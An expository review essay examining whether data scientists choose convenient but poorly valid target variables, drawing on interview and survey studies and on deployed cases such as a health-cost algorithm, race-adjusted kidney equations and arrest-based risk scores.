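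Nearly all of this evidence comes from what people say about their work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, two ran controlled experiments, and three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people as they work. Only nine included participants from Asia. Awareness in interviews may also have risen partly because companies have published policies on responsible AI, so employees now know which answers their employers want.

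### Whether to record ethnicity

Interviews are most useful for studying the choice of variables when they reveal disagreement about a particular one. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (Aquino, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 72 people who develop, sell, regulate or use medical AI. The largest groups were 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts and 10 developers. One topic was whether a medical model's data should include social information such as ethnicity or income.

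A few participants, mostly researchers and developers, wanted to leave out or mask identities that are subject to prejudice. One developer argued that a model that gives weight to ethnicity will favour or disfavour certain groups, and that ethnic categories "are human classifications, they are not scientific classifications". Many sociologists would agree with the second point but might still want to record ethnicity, because those categories affect how other people treat a patient, whether or not biology supports them.

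A mixed group of entrepreneurs, clinicians, consumer representatives and regulatory experts wanted models to include social data. A clinician said that a model without information on things like employment and housing would be biased or less accurate. A regulatory expert wanted to compare patient records with the census to find out who never comes in for care. Some of the group also saw dangers, and one pointed out that better facial recognition of people with darker skin could lead to more aggressive policing of them.

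Leaving a variable out may not help, as the invented school with its tutoring programme shows. If the school deleted the record of each student's group, a model that perfectly predicted requests for help would select the same students as before, but the staff would have no way to notice how few came from group B.

A substantial number of participants, mainly developers and regulatory experts, neither supported nor opposed including social data. They worried about how to record a complicated identity in a database field. One regulatory expert had ten different backgrounds and asked which of them to use. Aquino and colleagues give no counts for the three positions, did not ask every participant every question, and had no separate category for social scientists. Their interviews suggest that people in technical roles are more inclined to exclude social data, but don't show what a sociologist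 on the same project would have advised.

The same interviews contain examples of both failings that critics allege. Some participants, including developers, entrepreneurs and managers of screening programmes, denied that bias was a problem in medical AI. One developer thought that the internal organs of people from different backgrounds were probably similar, but added, "I don't know." Aquino and colleagues reply that hospitals serving minority patients in the United States tend to have worse imaging equipment and fewer specialists to interpret the images, so the records differ even where the organs do not. A sociologist of medicine could probably point this out to developers, but a clinician made the same mistake, insisting that "a rib fracture is a rib fracture" whatever the patient's colour or nationality.

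Another participant, a developer and researcher, said, "We're definitely using biased data sets," and explained that "we're using the data we can get". The claim about convenience seems to hold here, but the claim about a blind spot does not. The interview doesn't establish whether better data existed that the project could have afforded.

### Developers' values and the public's

If technical training made people care less about equity, developers should value fairness less than other people do. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked AI practitioners and a sample matched to the US population about 12 values, including fairness, privacy, safety and performance. Respondents picked the five most important values, rated several of them in settings such as a bank's loan decisions, and said which value should take priority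 when two conflicted. The final sample, which excluded people who failed attention checks, was 140 practitioners and 516 members of the public.

Practitioners rated most of the values as less important than the public did, which seems to support the critics. But they were more likely than the public to put fairness among their top five values, and less likely to choose performance. When fairness and performance conflicted, the public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness. This difference was not statistically significant after Jakesch and colleagues adjusted for traits such as gender and politics. About 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public, and this political difference accounted for about 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness.

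Familiarity with a discipline is more relevant here than job title. People familiar with machine learning rated the values much as others did and were no more likely to put performance above fairness. People familiar with user research, the nearest thing in the survey to social-science training, rated most of the values higher. But familiarity with user research made no significant difference to what people chose in any of the five conflicts between values. This counts against the remedy claim, because a team's preference for convenience shows only when the team has to give something up. The evidence is indirect, though. Respondents reported their own familiarity, and choosing accuracy over fairness in a survey is different from deciding not to spend a year collecting better data.

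Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of their original 175 practitioners through an open call on Twitter and the other 19 through mailing lists at a large technology company. A survey firm assembled the public sample to match the census. Practitioners who volunteer for a survey on ethical values probably care more about those values than their colleagues do, which makes the practitioners' low ratings more striking but their preference for fairness less trustworthy.

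Deng and colleagues compare four later surveys that asked practitioners to rank values such as fairness. Fairness ranked relatively high in the surveys published in 2022 and 2023 and lower in those from 2024 and 2025, but the samples and settings differed too much to show a decline.

A small follow-up study, *From Values to Frameworks* (Roberts and Zarrin, 2026), casts doubt on the practice of ranking values. Roberts and Zarrin interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to try to replicate the 2022 results and learn why people answered as they did. In one scenario, an agent gives more jobs to workers who accept overtime and irregular hours, and these workers tend to be male, young and childless. This is a typical problem with proxies, since willingness to work late may partly measure who has no children to look after.

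Most interviewees seldom reasoned from the listed values and instead talked about the law, company policy and what customers wanted. One software engineer, asked about responsibility in such cases, said it lies with the people who use a tool. An applied scientist thought that a correlation with gender, age or parental status would by itself show that the agent was unfair. Roberts and Zarrin noticed that people in technical roles more often proposed safeguards in the design, while product managers were split between commercial and moral arguments, but 11 people are too few to establish such a pattern. The interviews suggest a reason to distrust the larger surveys, because someone who selects "fairness" on a form may first consider the contract when making decisions at work.

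### Studying people or using existing data

Technical training might also affect what people accept as evidence, whatever their values. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about "human research", which means collecting data directly from people through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. Of those surveyed, 32 did technical work, 26 did "sociotechnical" work (which included psychology and other social science), 25 worked on governance (which covered policy, law and economics), and 10 were philosophers or did other conceptual work.

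Participants rated how useful various methods would be for each of four risks from AI, such as biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring. Some methods involved people, such as testing a change with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. For serious risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher than the others on a five-point scale, and technical researchers rated them 0.42 points higher. For milder future risks, the estimated advantage was 0.71 points smaller in every group, so sociotechnical researchers were almost indifferent (0.03 points) and technical researchers preferred the methods without people by 0.29 points.

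Technical researchers valued studies of people, at least where the danger was serious and present, and they recognized weaknesses in their own methods. One complained in an interview that colleagues were obsessed with reducing everything to a single score from 0 to 100, and said, "There is no construct validity." Technical researchers also reported collaborating across areas significantly less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers did. If the same is true of developers, those who would benefit most from a social scientist's advice may be the least likely to get it.

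Bo and colleagues then asked what had hindered participants from doing human research, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). These are the averages for four of the barriers:

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

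The preference for existing data is the closest thing here to a measure of computational convenience. Technical researchers reported it much more strongly than sociotechnical researchers did, and so did the governance group, some of whom are presumably economists or political scientists. Both fields are social sciences, and both often use data collected by others. Hiring an economist therefore might not stop a company's developers from using whatever data are at hand.

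Lack of time was the biggest barrier overall, at 2.6, and neither time nor money differed significantly between the groups. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had fully planned a study of how people work with AI, at about $300,000, but had to abandon it after losing a grant. One researcher had the training that critics say developers lack and already ran large studies of people but, according to a colleague, wanted to go back to benchmarks because a few months' work would produce a good result.

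Most participants worked in universities and only seven in industry, so they may not resemble the people who build commercial systems. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from a conference on safe and ethical AI and from their own networks, and most interviewees had some experience with human research or similar work. The researchers argue that the gap between disciplines is larger than they measured, because the people most hostile to studying humans probably did not take part. That is plausible if those people come mainly from technical fields, but the survey cannot confirm it.

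The difference between the groups could also have existed before any of them were trained, because people choose their disciplines. Someone who enjoys talking to strangers may become an ethnographer for that reason, and someone who finds human data messy may prefer computing. If the difference did exist before training, hiring social scientists would still bring a different attitude to evidence into a team, but a course for developers might not create one.

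Junior researchers can find it hard to pursue an interest in people, and several interviewees described advisers or institutions that discouraged such studies or saw no value in them. One woman in a theoretical research group feared that if she studied people, colleagues would dismiss it as women's work. A doctoral student whose adviser mainly wanted better benchmark scores planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

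## How data scientists choose variables in practice

Teams usually settle on a variable through weeks of small decisions that they wouldn't think to mention in a survey. Some researchers have joined developers at work, or asked them to retell a single project step by step, to see where convenience influences their choices.

The earliest of this research concerns expert systems, which many AI laboratories built in the 1980s. An expert system imitates a specialist, such as a doctor, by applying hand-written rules. Its builders, known as knowledge engineers, obtained the rules by interviewing the specialist. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did long fieldwork among knowledge engineers, and argued in *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) that they used the word "work" selectively. They left out whole kinds of activity, both when they described their own jobs and when they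 studied the specialists' jobs. The rules therefore covered only part of what the specialists knew, and the systems failed in real situations. Knowledge engineers called this falling off a "knowledge cliff" and regarded it as a purely technical problem, but Forsythe thought the engineers' unexamined assumptions had helped to cause it.

In a companion article, Forsythe compared the engineers' idea of knowledge with that of social scientists. According to Roy's short student essay, *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, the engineers relied on interviews, often with only one expert, and so recorded what that person could put into words. A social scientist would also have watched the expert at work and compared what the expert did with what the expert said. But Roy objects that other AI researchers were already discussing what a formal representation of knowledge leaves out, and suggests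 that Forsythe's engineers saw knowledge as a set of rules because their software accepted nothing else. If so, a sociologist using the same software might have come to see knowledge the same way.

*The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) cites another of Forsythe's observations, that many knowledge engineers were white, middle-class Western men whose systems reflected their own interests and perspectives. This observation concerns demographic diversity and does not show whether white, middle-class, male anthropologists would have written better rules.

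### A car-loan project and its shrinking target

Passi and Barocas give the fullest account of a team changing its target variable. One of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017 at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector, and kept more than 400 pages of field notes. They describe a project for a subsidiary, "CarCorp", that collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car. It sells these details to car dealers as "leads".

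CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some pointed to the person's salary, and others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock, but everyone on the business side agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. In practice this meant someone the dealer could finance. Dealers use different rules to approve people, so the first target variable was the individual dealer's decision, and the model would send each person to the dealer most likely to approve them.

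The company had processed nearly two million leads that year, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, since they had little to gain from it. The data scientists said they could not match people to dealers without those records, and told the business team to invest in collecting them. In the meantime, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

They turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. American law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about 10% of its leads. They now planned to predict the range for the other 90%. This was awkward too, because the ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. One supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500.

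While a data scientist was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts offered a shortcut. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan, so the model only had to predict whether the score was above or below 500. But many people were in the 476–525 range, and the models did little better than a coin toss at separating those above 500 from those below. Free tax data by postcode did not help. Nobody could tell whether commercial credit data would help without buying it, so the team didn't buy it. The project stopped two months later.

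Each change had a specific cause, such as uncooperative dealers, a legal restriction or the suppliers' formats. The data scientists had identified the better variable and asked for it, and the business analysts came up with the cut-off at 500. The critics' description of programmers who prefer easy data to good data doesn't fit this part of the story well.

The first plan matched people to dealers using a model that learned from the dealers' past decisions, so someone with a score of 480 would still have had a chance of reaching a willing dealer. The last plan used a cut-off of 500, which would have excluded that person even if dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not think the first plan was clearly fairer, because such a model also learns dealers' prejudices. If a dealer had been turning away good customers from one neighbourhood, matching would have stopped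 sending them to that dealer, whereas the cut-off might have kept sending those with scores above 500. The staff never explicitly debated any of this.

One member of the data science team was a researcher studying how such choices are made, and the account does not mention any attempt by that researcher to start the missing debate. A team can therefore include such a researcher and still not have the debate. However, observers have good reasons not to steer the people they study, so this is little evidence of what a social scientist hired to give advice would have done.

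A business analyst gave the best explanation of why the model had failed. People come to CarCorp because they have trouble getting credit, so the model had to distinguish between different kinds of poor credit rather than between good and bad credit. He said there are thousands of reasons for poor credit, and the data captured few of them. Psychologists who study tests call a similar problem restriction of range, though the analyst didn't use the term.

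### Five criteria, some firmer than others

To find patterns across projects, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in late 2023, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each. The interviewees first described one of their own projects. Then they worked through an invented case, such as choosing what a model of "academically at-risk" students should predict, and saw how well models could predict each possible outcome.

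The interviewees balanced five criteria when choosing a target: validity, predictability, simplicity, portability, and the resources it would require. Predictability was how accurately a model could predict the target. Simplicity mattered because colleagues had to understand the system and keep it running. Portability meant the definition would still work in another school or clinic.

Everything on this list except validity could count as convenience, but choosing data for convenience is not necessarily selfish. One interviewee, who worked on an online mathematics tutor, could rarely get standard test scores, partly because school districts restricted data sharing. This person would not have recommended more testing even if there had been more opportunities for it. Every test takes time out of a crowded school calendar, so using the convenient data was also easier on the children.

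Critics should worry more that interviewees held to some criteria less firmly than others. They would accept a less valid target if the stakes seemed low or if they thought they could compensate elsewhere, for example by changing the user interface. But several had a fixed minimum for accuracy. One went ahead only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a common measure, the area under the curve. A model that scores 0.7 has a 70% chance of ranking a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, compared with 50% for guessing.

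Guerdan and colleagues think accuracy gets this protection because it can be expressed as a single number, whereas validity requires several kinds of evidence and some judgement. If a team requires a score of at least 0.7, for example, it will choose a doubtful target that scores 0.74 over a sound one that scores 0.66, even though nobody has argued that the doubtful target is better. The researchers call the gradual lowering of a requirement "standard erosion" and found signs of it in several projects, where people had weakened their demands on validity to gain accuracy or simplicity. This seems a more plausible explanation for bad variables than open indifference to equity.

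### Five ways to rework a target

When a target failed one of the criteria, the data scientists reworked it. Guerdan and colleagues identify five strategies for doing this, some of which endanger validity much more than others.

Piggybacking means borrowing a formulation from an earlier project. One interviewee, working on university admissions, proposed predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had done so. Another borrowed the usual accuracy measure for essay-scoring software, quadratic weighted kappa, and ended up with a model that almost never gave the top score of 6. Some students rewrote their essays 30 to 60 times trying to get a 6.

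A likely reason is that the measure penalises a wrong score by the square of its distance from the right one, which favours cautious predictions. Suppose an essay has a 45% chance of deserving a 6, a 35% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 4. Predicting 6 gives an average squared error of 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.15. Predicting 5 gives 0.45 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.65, a lower error even though 6 is the most probable score. (This example leaves out the full measure's correction for chance agreement.) After seeing how the first measure affected students, the interviewee switched to one that gave them some chance of a perfect score.

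Composing combines several outcomes into one target. An interviewee who wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students began with their high-school grades and standardised test scores. The tests were supposed to show what a student knew, and any gap between that and the grades was supposed to show effort:

work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores.

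If a student's test scores predict a grade average of 3.4 and the actual average is 2.9, the difference is −0.5, a sign of poor work ethic. While teaching a first-year class, the interviewee noticed that students with low predicted work ethic were more willing than others to copy homework. The predictions also closely matched who stayed in college and graduated. Guerdan and colleagues count these observations as evidence that the measure is valid.

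The two checks are weak evidence that the number measures effort. A student who works night shifts or looks after younger siblings may also get lower grades than her test scores predict. She may copy homework because she has no time to do it, and leave college because she runs out of money. The model would pass both checks even if it measured hardship instead of effort, and calling the result "work ethic" would then mean blaming students for being poor. The interviewee did know the setting from teaching students, and the idea came partly from that experience.

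Colleagues can also reject composing even when it improves validity. Another interviewee tried to measure student "engagement" with a latent variable model, a statistical method that infers an unobserved quantity from several recorded ones and that measurement specialists recommend. Software engineers and product managers distrusted the model when it contradicted their beliefs about new features of the product. The interviewee went back to single outcomes that these colleagues regarded as "hard data".

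Swapping, or replacing one outcome with another, provides the clearest case of computational convenience in the interviews. A researcher working on complications of diabetes first tried to predict heart disease, found it difficult, and switched to a measure of kidney function that was closely related to the biological markers in the data. But the markers overlapped so much with the definition of the new outcome that it was unclear whether the model had discovered anything. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a new prediction method, but said the problem would matter more if doctors were going to use the model.

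In bridging, data scientists use a cheap measure in place of an expensive one but test it against the expensive one where possible. The interviewee with the mathematics tutor needed to know whether changes to the text had helped struggling readers, but had reading scores from only a small fraction of schools. A colleague had suggested in a paper that behaviour in an early lesson might reveal reading ability. The team trained a model on that lesson, compared its predictions with the scores the team had, and then used the model for the other students. Much the same validity check would help the invented school with its tutoring programme. The interviewee arrived at it because the budget didn't allow anything better. The method still assumes that the schools with scores resemble those without, which may not be true if only better-funded schools give the test.

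Refining means adjusting the definition of a target in small steps. A data scientist working with veterinary records found that vets could recognise a diabetic dog but could not say which database entries would identify one. They reached a usable definition after 20 to 30 rounds of looking for misclassified animals in the clinical notes and adding rules, such as one based on white blood cell count. The data scientist would accept errors in 10% of cases if the definition covered the main features of the disease.

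### How they checked a target, and why one of them gave up

Few of the interviewees used the language of measurement theory, but many checked validity in ways that a psychologist would recognise. In the hypothetical healthcare case, one objected to using length of stay to measure how ill patients are, because someone can spend 12 hours in an emergency department for reasons such as crowding or a shortage of staff. Another, who wanted to detect students who clicked through hints without thinking, looked at hint use and response time as well as wrong answers, because a student can try hard and still be wrong.

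Other checks started from the records. One team printed out student essays and asked employees who had been teachers to explain why a marker had given a particular score. An interviewee in healthcare compared how often a disease appeared in the diagnostic codes with how common it was known to be. A third, whose model picked out the clinically relevant parts of medical records, ran a field study to see whether it saved doctors time. It did, but this doesn't rule out that doctors were missing important information, which can also save time.

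Much of this checking relied on people who knew the setting. The vet and the former teachers could tell whether a record was right about a particular animal or essay. They would have been less help with an error that affected every record and that everyone in their profession shared.

Only one of the projects in these interviews ended because of a flaw in the target's validity. A data scientist was building a model to find patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, and the first version predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill, so the records provided little information about the ordinary patients on whom the clinic would use the model. The team considered several workarounds but found none adequate, and the data scientist gave up the project even though several groups in the organisation wanted it finished.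 CarCorp's managers, by contrast, had stopped their project because the model couldn't predict its target.

### What fairness researchers can afford

If a lack of concern for equity were the main obstacle, computer scientists who specialise in fairness should not face it. Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed ten of them in 2022 for *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024). All were senior researchers in Europe who had led research projects, and most belonged to an EU-funded project to develop interdisciplinary methods for fair AI. The interviewers asked about their daily work to find out when research that involved social scientists or affected people was "doable", a term from the sociologist Joan Fujimura. A problem is doable when the experiment, the laboratory's staff and money, and the demands of funders, partners and journals all fit together, and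 somebody has to spend time making them fit.

In one project, the choice of target variable was determined by budget. A professor working with a bank on a fair credit-scoring model wanted to build several versions that predicted default within different periods, such as six months or a year, so that users could choose the period they needed. The bank's budget would not cover building and maintaining them all.

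Staffing was harder still, because research grants typically last three to five years and laboratory heads have to keep their people employed from one grant to the next. They often fit a project to the staff they already have. One professor thought it important to make teams more diverse but saw that keeping existing staff got in the way. A laboratory in this position can add a sociologist only if it finds extra money or lets someone go.

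Several interviewees had tried to include studies with users, but treated them as an extra and cut them back when deadlines approached. One could not think of a project in which a real end user had tried the research software. Pressure to publish also encouraged teams to choose questions they could answer quickly.

Some of what made fairness research possible also narrowed it. According to the interviewees, most computer scientists did not see fairness as a research problem before about 2015. One recalled searching the internet for "fair analytics" and finding a job fair. The pioneers won colleagues over by presenting fairness as a familiar kind of problem, with a biased dataset to analyse and a number to improve. Numbers were also easy for companies to request and for regulators to check. But Fahimi and colleagues warn that people may come to see as unfair only what a fairness metric measures.

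Companies and public bodies such as hospitals supplied data and funding, and in return had a say in the questions. Two interviewees said that their commercial partners had become interested in fairness because of existing or expected laws. This suggests that regulation may free up more money for better variables than education does, although a company that only wants to comply may pay for no more than the law requires.

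A few researchers had included other kinds of knowledge in their projects. A British professor said that he had to negotiate for collaboration with social scientists. A Greek researcher had worked on a project whose partners included organisations representing disabled users of products. Fahimi and colleagues recommend including such collaboration in grant proposals so that the schedule and budget allow for it from the start.

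The researchers improvised when they couldn't do the full work. A Dutch professor sent doctoral students to partner organisations for what he called "short ethnographic studies". The students had no formal training and stayed for several days, while ethnographers normally spend much longer in the field. Another researcher wanted to find out how users would see an algorithm, and asked his own colleagues to stand in for them. Teams make the same kind of substitution with target variables. He would probably have learned in a sampling course why this was a problem, but he still wouldn't have had time to recruit anyone else.

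One early contributor to the field, a Belgian professor, thought that computer scientists should concentrate on accuracy and on distortions in the data, and leave "political" questions alone. His position reflected a view about who should decide such questions, not a lack of knowledge or money. Some of the critics who distrust technical teams with questions of justice might agree with him.

### Missing concepts or missing data

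Developers may choose poor variables because they lack the concepts to see what is wrong with them, or because they know what is wrong but have nothing better to use.

The second reading explains more of the individual choices. CarCorp's data scientists asked for the dealers' decisions, and the data scientist on the coeliac project said that "you can't create data that don't exist." The diabetes researcher could explain exactly why kidney function was a doubtful target. The essay-scoring interviewee knew about models with several outcomes but gave up on them because they made the software unreliable.

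Yet that project is also the best evidence for the first reading. After it ended, the data scientist came across case-control methods, techniques from medical statistics that were well suited to the problem. The data scientist's machine-learning background had not covered them. The data scientist had noticed the flaw only because they happened to read biostatistics out of interest. A colleague with the usual training who didn't read biostatistics might have delivered the accurate but useless model. Better training might therefore have saved the project, but that training would have been in biostatistics, which is not a social science.

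The first reading also fits the work-ethic measure and the silence at CarCorp about people with scores below 500, because in neither case did anyone report noticing a problem and having to accept it. These are also the cases where the missing knowledge was about people's circumstances rather than statistical technique, so they come closest to what the critics have in mind. But there are few of them, and silence is hard to interpret. Staff who privately worried about rejected borrowers may have thought a business meeting was the wrong place to say so.

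The interviews probably understate data scientists' ignorance. Guerdan and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and accepted only those with graduate training related to education or healthcare, or at least a year of full-time work in such a field. Many of the most inventive examples came from people with long experience, and novices may check less and know fewer strategies. Participants may also remember noticing flaws in their own projects earlier than they did.

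None of these studies compared developers with social scientists doing the same job. Guerdan and colleagues could have come close, because their eligibility criteria allowed people trained in the learning sciences, which draw on psychology and education research. But they don't report what participants had studied, only their sector, experience, job and type of employer. Readers therefore can't tell whether the person who measured "work ethic" by subtraction was a computer scientist or had a doctorate in the learning sciences.

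## Deployed systems whose variables were challenged

Interviews seldom reveal what a doubtful variable did to the people in the data. Systems that hospitals, courts and schools have put into use are better evidence on that point, because outsiders have sometimes had enough data to check them. Critics have challenged the variables in these four:

| System | What its users wanted to know | Variable in dispute | Why it was convenient |
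|---|---|---|---|
| Software that selects patients for extra care | Health need | Medical spending | Insurers already record every payment |
| Equations for kidney function | How well the kidneys filter | Race, as an input | The patient's file usually states it |
| Scores for defendants | Future crime | Future arrest | Police and courts keep the records |
| Wisconsin's dropout warnings | Which students need help | On-time graduation, predicted from state data | Schools already had to report the data |

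### Spending in place of sickness

American health systems run programmes that give very sick patients dedicated nurses and extra appointments. This help is expensive, so health systems use software to suggest who should get it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools at an academic hospital. The tool automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and referred everyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor for consideration.

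The software was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. This choice was defensible because sick people's care costs more, the programmes exist partly to save money, and health has no single measure. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools.

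Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the inputs and the medical records, a combination that outsiders rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

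Comparing the predictions with actual costs would have revealed almost none of this, because at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The problem arose between being ill and receiving care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All of them had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare keep poorer patients away, and that distrust of doctors and discrimination by them also contribute. The invented school made the same mistake when it counted requests for help.

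To isolate the effect of the prediction target, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each predicted. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
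| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The change of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but made the selection somewhat less useful to a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients. The same article also reports a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but the second figure comes from a simulation and was not produced by any model. The researchers took the original scores and repeatedly replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

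Chronic conditions are also a proxy for need. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so even the third model may understate need among people with poor access to care.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost. This target cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. They planned to include an improved version in a later release.

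The manufacturer already had the data that exposed the fault, unlike the data scientists at CarCorp, who lacked the records they wanted. It seems either to have overlooked the fault or to have had no commercial reason to look for it. But Obermeyer and colleagues do not say what the builders had studied, so the case cannot show that computer scientists were to blame. The researchers who found the fault worked in public health, medicine and health policy, and at a business school. Clinical training alone did little to correct it. Doctors had the final say over many enrolments, but 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores.

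### The race term in kidney equations

Measuring directly how fast a person's kidneys filter blood is slow and awkward. Doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that shows up in an ordinary blood test, together with age and sex. The equation that the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration issued in 2009 also had a term for race, which *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* gives as a multiplier of 1.159:

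estimate for a Black patient = 1.159 × estimate for any other patient with the same creatinine, age and sex.

The difference could determine when someone began to wait for a transplant. In the United States, a patient who is not on dialysis starts to collect waiting time once the estimate falls to 20. If the equation gave 18 before adjusting for race, a White patient would qualify, but a Black patient with the same blood test would get 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9, which is too high to qualify.

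The equation used race as a proxy for something about the body that it did not measure. The usual suggestion was muscle, because muscle produces creatinine. But people classed as Black do not all have the same kind of body. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that the Black participants in the American collaboration's data were African Americans, while a European consortium recruited its Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo. Cystatin C, another blood marker, can replace or supplement creatinine, but a hospital has to order another test.

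Anyone could see the race variable in the equation. Critics argued that race is a social category and a bad substitute for biology, and that the inflated estimates delayed treatment. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. In 2021 the collaboration refitted its equation without race.

The new equation also has drawbacks. If Black and other patients really do differ on average in how creatinine relates to kidney function, for whatever reason, a single equation based on creatinine will tend to underestimate kidney function in one group and overestimate it in the other. A patient with a lower estimate is referred to a specialist sooner, but a doctor may also reduce or withhold a drug. In *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient*, which covered 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones, switching equations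 hardly changed the dosing of diabetes drugs or who could take them.

Transplant centres have had to restore the waiting time that Black candidates lost. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined this process at one centre, where 274 Black patients were eligible. Of these, 109 got time back, with an average of 2.7 years and a maximum of 21. Another 104 got nothing because the centre did not have the old laboratory results it needed. Nine had died. Patients whose earlier care had left few records had less chance of getting time back.

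McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, says health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide change in how clinicians make decisions about medicines.

Medical researchers wrote the equation with the race term, and the same collaboration later removed the term. Computer scientists had no special part in either decision. The case is therefore evidence against the criticism that relying on convenient variables is peculiar to computing. It is weaker evidence against the call for social scientists, because clinical training is not social-science training. An anthropologist would very likely have asked in 2009 what the race variable stood in for, but the kidney specialists might not have changed a formula that fitted their data.

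### Leaving race out, or putting it in

The software that predicted cost and the kidney equation both disadvantaged Black patients, although only the equation used race as an input. A simple rule about whether to include race would therefore have missed one of the two problems.

A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have nevertheless given up race-based tools, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) by KFF, an American health-policy research organisation. One controversial tool was a calculator for women considering a vaginal birth after a caesarean. It lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women, which discouraged them from trying.

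In *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, Were, Li and colleagues (2025) advise developers to include race only when it can make a model fairer and they understand what it represents in their data. They warn that deleting race can do more harm if it is correlated with differences in health that no other variable captures. They recommend first asking whether income, language, education or location could replace or supplement race. In one study they cite, adding such information improved predictions of which Black patients would die in hospital.

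The race variable is often unreliable. American administrative databases record race wrongly more often for people who are not White, staff sometimes guess it instead of asking, and the official categories change. Were and colleagues, who come from medicine, informatics, statistics, computing, law and ethics, warn that specialists of any one kind may see only part of the problem. They want developers to consult the racial groups concerned as well.

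Their advice would probably have kept the race multiplier out of the kidney function equation, since nobody could say with confidence what race represented there. The advice is harder to apply when a developer has a plausible explanation of what race represents but no data to test it. Counting published papers can show how often researchers use race without giving a reason, but not which reasons are good enough.

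### Arrests in place of crimes

Courts that use risk scores want to know who will commit another crime. Nobody has a record of who committed every crime, so developers predict arrests, which police already record. Passi and Barocas use arrests as their example of a target variable that is less accurate for some groups than for others.

Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from each of two neighbourhoods, and 200 in each commit another crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 60% of its reoffenders, but only 40% in the second. The records show 120 reoffenders in the first and 80 in the second. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first group 50% riskier, although both groups reoffended at the same rate.

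The size of the real error is much less certain than in the health-cost case. Obermeyer and colleagues could check spending against blood tests, but no comparable check exists for unreported burglaries. Surveys of victims help with some crimes but not with others, such as drug dealing, where nobody involved has a reason to report it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* cites work by Fogliato and colleagues (2021) that questions arrest as a measure of offending because its validity may differ by race. The error may also differ in size, or even direction, between assault and drug possession.

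Arrests have no obvious replacement as the target variable. Convictions exclude some mistaken arrests but also reflect the decisions of prosecutors and juries. Restricting the target to violent crime removes many of the offences where police have the most discretion, but leaves fewer cases to learn from.

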